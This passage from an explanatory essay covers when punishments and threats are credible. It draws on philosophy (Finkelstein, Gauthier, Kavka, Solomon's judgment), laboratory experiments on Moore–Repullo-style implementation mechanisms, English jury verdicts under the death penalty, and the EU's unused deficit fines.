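In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) reports that Gauthier later gave up this argument too. The first threat under a policy might fail before the policy had brought any benefit, and the threatener would then have no reason to begin.

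Finkelstein proposes that making a threat brings an immediate benefit, a better chance of deterrence, whether or not the threat then works. A lottery ticket likewise gives its buyer a chance of winning even if it loses. On this view, carrying out the threat is rational if the better chance of deterrence was worth more than everything the threatener loses by carrying it out.

In Finkelstein's example, Abigail wants to stop Burt from applying for a job and threatens to tell his wife about his affair. Stopping him is worth $1,000 to her, and telling his wife would cost her $300. The threat lowers the chance that he applies from 80 to 60 per cent, which is worth $200 to her. Under Gauthier's 1984 account, the threat is justified because its *expected* cost, 0.6 × $300 = $180, is less than $200. Finkelstein rejects the threat because Abigail will have to pay the full $300 if it fails, which is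 more than $200.

This test is much stricter about disastrous threats but does not quite remove the difficulty. Once Burt has applied, Abigail has lost her better chance of stopping him, and telling his wife will not restore it. Finkelstein acknowledges that the account will not persuade anyone who rejects Gauthier's view of assurances. Such a reader might still accept David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), which treats making a threat and carrying it out as separate moral questions.

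### When the victim is innocent

Finkelstein applies the same test to morality, weighing the full moral harm of the punishment against the moral value of the improved chance of deterrence. The test might permit police to shoot at a dangerous suspect who ignores a warning to stop, but it would not permit a town to install a machine gun that fires at people who walk on the courthouse lawn, however clear the warning signs. The philosopher Larry Alexander had accepted the machine gun, arguing that a threat against a wrongful act is legitimate if the wrongdoer has notice of it, and that a machine may then carry it out.

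Even Alexander's argument would not help Solomon, because the child can do nothing to avoid the sword, whereas a trespasser who has read the sign can stay off the lawn. The true mother can save the child only by giving up her claim. Kavka's argument covers innocent victims, but only if the punishment does roughly no more harm than the offence, and the child's death would be much worse than his growing up with the wrong woman.

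Kavka also thinks bluffing will usually be a promising alternative, so he expects few real cases in which a defender needs the intention itself. Solomon's bluff worked once, but Finkelstein points out that people would see through bluffs that were part of a regular practice, so a judge who heard such disputes every week could not rely on them.

Whether the designer should bind herself to punish depends partly on whether the parties agreed to the punishment in advance. Finkelstein defends penalty clauses in contracts when both parties expect to gain from them and no third party suffers. A buyer and a seller could accept Moore and Repullo's fines on these grounds, even though an honest buyer may have to pay one after a false challenge. They chose the contract and accepted the risk of an undeserved fine with it. The two women in Solomon's case never agreed to his rules, and the child could not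 have agreed to them.

Finkelstein also rejects punishing one person merely to deter others, because violence against someone has to be justifiable in that person's own case. The objection applies to a judge who would protect his reputation by carrying out a threat against an innocent person, even if doing so led the next hundred disputants to tell the truth.

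## What do experiments and real penalties show about punishments nobody wants to impose?

Even when a designer has committed to punish, she still needs participants to react as the theory predicts. Economists have tested whether they do in laboratory experiments, where a computer imposes fines automatically and participants cannot ask for a refund. These experiments show what people believe about each other and whether they retaliate, but not whether a judge would carry out the punishment. Evidence about that has to come from real enforcers, such as juries and governments.

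### Honest buyers who fear a fine

In the main experiment by Aghion and colleagues, 348 students at the University of Melbourne played a version of Moore and Repullo's mechanism. A buyer and a seller traded a container that was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and in the basic version both knew the value. The buyer stated a value and paid half of it unless the seller challenged him. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the container for 5 more than the value he had stated. As in the earlier example, the seller received the fine if the buyer bought the container, but if the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25.

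| What happens when the value is 70 | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says 70, no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Buyer says 70, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Buyer says 20, no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer says 20, seller challenges, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |

The later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and only 4 per cent of honest reports of 70. Buyers accepted the second offer more than 90 per cent of the time after a lie and always refused it after telling the truth. But when the value was 70, buyers lied 31 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of them were still lying in the last four of the ten rounds.

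To find out why, the researchers ran further sessions with 90 people and paid buyers for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge them. Buyers were too pessimistic about honesty and too optimistic about lying:

| | What sellers did | What buyers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge after the truth | 9% | 30% |
| Chance of a challenge after a lie | 85% | 59% |
| Average payoff from the truth | 29.5 | 16.8 |
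| Average payoff from a lie | 26.0 | 36.5 |

The payoffs in the last two rows follow from these percentages and the rules of the game. Honesty actually paid slightly better, but a buyer with average beliefs would have expected a lie to pay more than twice as much. Buyers who expected to earn more by lying made 73 per cent of the honest reports of 70. Much of the honesty therefore came from a dislike of lying rather than from the fines, which supports Kartik and colleagues' idea of building mechanisms on a preference for truth.

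Experience did not correct these beliefs, partly because buyers who always lied never saw how sellers treated honest reports. About 27 per cent of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds and told nearly two thirds of all lies.

Aghion and colleagues then removed the seller's right to challenge a report of 70. In theory this changes nothing, because no seller would use that right. But in new sessions with 82 people, lies fell to 7 per cent among those who played this version after some practice. The unused punishment had made buyers less honest, because they could avoid the risk of it by lying. Designers can't always remove it, because the simpler mechanism works only in certain settings, such as when just one party's preferences depend on the state.

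Small doubts about the value made lying more common. Buyers who had seen a sign of high value lied in 46 per cent of cases when each trader's information was 95 per cent accurate, and in 52 per cent when it was 90 per cent accurate. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, lies were about as common as at 95 per cent.

Maskin suggested to the researchers that people who write their own contract would discuss how to act under it, and might then fear each other less. The students could not do this, so real contracts might work better than the experiment suggests.

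### Threats that people carry out after all

In Moore and Repullo's theory, a lying buyer cannot deter the seller by threatening to refuse the second offer, because refusing would cost him money. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that many buyers refuse anyway.

The seller first chose how much effort to put into a good. Low effort cost her 30 and made the good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort cost her 120 and made it worth 260. The pair could therefore earn a joint total of 90 with low effort or 140 with high. The buyer then reported the value, which determined the price, and the seller could challenge the report. The fine was 250.

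Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer reports 240, which saves him 15. If the seller challenges him, he pays a fine of 250 and can then buy the good for 245. If he retaliates by refusing to buy, he gives up a gain of 15, while the seller loses the price of 245 and his fine of 250, and has to pay 250 herself. Her total loss is 745, so each dollar of damage costs him about two cents. To discourage retaliation, Aghion and colleagues chose numbers for their experiment that made a lying buyer give up 60 cents per dollar of damage.

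In the original version of the game, buyers told small lies like this one in 54 per cent of cases after high effort. Sellers challenged only 26 per cent of them. Across both levels of effort, sellers challenged 64 small lies, and buyers refused the second offer in 56 of those cases, according to the paper's online appendix.

Confusion alone cannot explain this. People who make random mistakes but still choose the better-paying option more often than the worse one will refuse at most half the time. Lying also varied with the buyers' tendency to retaliate against unkind treatment, which a questionnaire had measured two weeks earlier. After high effort, buyers who scored above the median were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie, controlling for their beliefs about challenges. This makes sense if they knew they would retaliate and expected sellers to fear it.

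Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that the seller is in a weaker position to retaliate than the buyer. The buyer has already paid his fine when he decides whether to refuse, but the seller can still avoid hers by not challenging the buyer's lie. A buyer who is only slightly vengeful may therefore refuse, while even a very vengeful seller may decide against challenging.

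### Smaller fines and better training

Fehr and colleagues tried several changes. One version lowered the price the buyer paid when there was no challenge, so he had more to lose by provoking one. Another combined those lower prices with a fine of 80. A third kept the original rules but added intensive training, in which participants practised against a computer that always maximised its own payoff. The table covers cases in the first ten rounds of each version where the seller had chosen high effort.

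| Version | People | Honest reports | Small lies | Small lies challenged | Second offers refused after a small lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | at most 46% | 54% | 26% | 94% |
| Lower prices | 52 | 46% | 15% | 67% | 80% |
| Lower prices, fine of 80 | 40 | 29% | 10% | 100% | 56% |
| Original with training | 80 | 66% | 19% | 72% | 55% |

With lower prices, buyers reported more than the true value in 38 per cent of cases because they feared that a seller might challenge a true report. In a further test, the rules prevented sellers from challenging true reports, and these overstatements almost disappeared. A real designer could not write such a rule, because she would have to know which reports were true.

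The smaller fine made sellers willing to challenge, but it also made large lies attractive. A buyer who reported the minimum of 100 could pay the fine of 80, buy the good for 105 and be sure of earning 75. If he told the truth, he would earn 90 without a challenge and lose 80 with one. He could therefore expect to earn more from the large lie if he thought the chance of a false challenge was above 9 per cent. Buyers told this lie in 41 per cent of cases. A small fine can thus lead buyers to lie and pay it to avoid the risk of a false challenge.

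Training made buyers more honest, but they still refused about half of the second offers that followed a small lie. Pairs earned 54.5 on average, counting rounds with low effort, which is less than the 90 they could have earned from low effort without the mechanism. In a second phase, either party could opt out of the mechanism before the seller chose her effort, and buyers did so 57 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on which of the four versions they played.

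Fehr and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond the prices they chose. In any mechanism of this form that makes the price depend on the value, buyers will sometimes lie under some mix of vengeful and forgiving people.

Abreu and Matsushima's method avoids large fines by splitting the decision into many small decisions, but Aghion and colleagues cite two experiments that cast doubt on it. In one, versions with 8 and 12 stages worked worse than one with 4 stages, although only the longer versions made honesty the best strategy in theory. In the other, people reasoned through only a few steps.

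### Mechanisms that did better

Fehr and colleagues used what they had learned to design a mechanism in which sellers are more likely to be angry enough to challenge a buyer's lie. With intensive training, sellers chose high effort in 366 of 400 rounds, and after high effort more than nine in ten reports by buyers and by sellers were true. Without it, they chose high effort in 278 of 400 rounds, and about three quarters of the reports that followed were true. The new rules helped, but people also had to understand them well.

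Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, tested the simultaneous report mechanism, which Gans and Holden adapted for Solomon. It relies less on people's reasoning than Moore and Repullo's mechanism does. Participants must initially expect each other to act sensibly, but the result does not depend on what they conclude after a surprising move. The mechanism is also robust in theory to small doubts about the state. In the laboratory, it produced high rates of truth-telling both with and without such doubts. Chen and colleagues report that it led to more honesty and efficiency than several other mechanisms, and that people were willing to use it when they had a choice.

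These results are encouraging for contracts in which a program or an escrow agent already holds the money, because participants in the laboratory also know that a computer will charge even an honest person. They are weaker support for Solomon's version of the mechanism, which threatens to send a child to strangers.

### Deterrents and dead letters

A rarely used punishment may be an excellent deterrent or a *dead letter*, a rule that nobody enforces. The number of punishments doesn't show which. Suppose 1,000 people could break a rule, and the authorities punish 9 for breaking it. The threat is probably working if only 10 people broke the rule, but not if 300 did.

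To tell them apart, we need to know how many people broke the rule and how often the enforcers acted when they knew about it. The experiments measure both. In the original game of Fehr and colleagues, most small lies went unpunished, although the seller knew about every one. The computer would have enforced the fine perfectly, but only if the seller triggered it, and most sellers didn't do so for small lies because they correctly expected buyers to retaliate.

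Outside the laboratory, researchers often don't know how many people broke a rule, but they can still learn from how enforcers respond when the penalty changes.

### Juries that would not convict

James Andreoni explained in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) why a harsher penalty can encourage crime. Jurors are seldom certain that a defendant is guilty. Convicting an innocent person is worse when the penalty is harsher, so jurors demand stronger evidence. A criminal may then face a larger penalty but a much smaller chance of receiving it.

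For example, suppose a juror assigns a loss of 10 to acquitting a guilty person and a loss equal to the penalty, *P*, to convicting an innocent one. She votes to convict if she thinks the probability of guilt is above *P*/(*P* + 10). The third column of the table shows how often the evidence against a guilty defendant is assumed to be that strong.

| Penalty | Probability of guilt required | Guilty defendants convicted | Average penalty for the guilty |
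|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 70% | 7 |
| 90 | 90% | 30% | 27 |
| 990 | 99% | 2% | 19.8 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 90 improves deterrence, but raising it to 990 weakens it. Andreoni concluded that penalties should fit the crime, even if their only purpose is to deter. The argument relies on jurors having doubts, because jurors who were always certain could convict at any penalty without fear of a mistake.

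English courts provide a test because Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times in the nineteenth century. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) used records from 1772 to 1871 from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. They compared how verdicts changed for crimes that stopped being capital with how they changed over the same period for other crimes, which removes trends that affected all trials, such as better policing. They also studied the American Revolution, which temporarily stopped Britain from shipping convicts overseas and so made punishments milder. Here they could only compare verdicts before and after, which is weaker evidence because other things changed during the war.

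Juries became more likely to convict after punishments became milder. Bindler and Hjalmarsson describe the effect as large, statistically significant and permanent, and they found it across categories of crime. The effect also differed between male and female defendants, so jurors may have been influenced by greater sympathy for some defendants as well as by doubt about the evidence.

This suggests that enforcers were reluctant to impose the death penalty. If it had gone unused only because it deterred people, abolishing it might have increased crime, but it would have given juries no reason to convict a larger share of defendants. A higher conviction rate could also have come from victims, who usually brought their own prosecutions in this period. Some may have refused to send a thief to the gallows and started bringing strong cases once the penalty was milder. In that case too, the harsh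 penalty would have discouraged the people who had to enforce it.

For many years, theft from a house was a capital crime only if the goods were worth at least 40 shillings, and juries often valued them at 39 to spare the defendant. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". In 1830 bankers from more than 200 towns asked Parliament to abolish the death penalty for forgery because it made convictions too hard to obtain. They were the likely victims of forgery, so they had good reason to want an effective deterrent.

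Bindler and Hjalmarsson's results show that the death penalty was less certain in practice than in law, but the verdicts do not measure how many crimes it prevented. A small chance of hanging may have deterred some people even though juries often acquitted. Drawing on these results, Hjalmarsson says in an article by the American Economic Association that a death penalty for drug trafficking today might fail to deter if police, prosecutors, juries and judges considered it disproportionate.

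A designer might try to avoid this problem by hiding the penalty from jurors. *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions* (Teitcher, 2017) notes that jurors in most American criminal trials decide only whether the defendant is guilty. But anecdotal evidence suggests that they guess at the punishment and take it into account. If they imagine a harsher penalty than the real one, secrecy could make them more reluctant to convict. Several legal scholars therefore want courts to tell jurors the possible sentence.

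### Fines that European governments did not want to collect

The European Union requires its member governments to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income. The European Commission proposes penalties, and ministers from the member governments vote on them in the Council. A minister who votes for a fine may later have to argue against one for her own country. In 2003 the ministers declined to move France and Germany a step closer to sanctions, although both had broken the limit.

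A 2011 reform tried to make the threat more credible. It set a standard fine of 0.2 per cent of annual income for a euro country that failed to act against an excessive deficit. A fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. But the Commission could still propose a smaller fine, or none, if economic circumstances were exceptional or the country made a reasoned request.

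In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The standard fines would have been about €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission proposed to cancel the fines, and in August the Council set both at zero. By the next major reform, in 2024, the Council had still never fined a country for an excessive deficit.

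The Council formally established that two countries had broken the rules and then chose not to fine them, so obedience clearly does not explain why the penalty went unused. Both countries brought their deficits below 3 per cent within the next few years, but their economies were also recovering, so we cannot attribute the improvement to the threat of fines. That threat may still have persuaded other governments to borrow less. To find out, we would have to know what their deficits would have been without it, which we cannot infer from the absence of fines.

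The enforcers had reason to hesitate, because fining a government for an excessive deficit takes money from it and makes the deficit larger.

The ministers were more willing to punish false reports. In 2015 the Council fined Spain €19 million because the region of Valencia had misrepresented its deficit figures, and in 2018 it fined Austria €27 million over figures from Salzburg. These fines were far smaller than the ones the Council cancelled in 2016, and they punished misconduct rather than a result partly due to a recession. Either difference could explain why the ministers went ahead.

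The 2024 reform cut the fine for failing to act to at most 0.05 per cent of a country's annual income, payable every six months until the country acts. For Spain in 2016, this would have been up to about €540 million each time. The Commission had argued that lower amounts would make the fines easier to use. If ministers also waived these smaller fines after finding a country in breach, it would suggest they object to fining each other at all, not just to the size of the fine.
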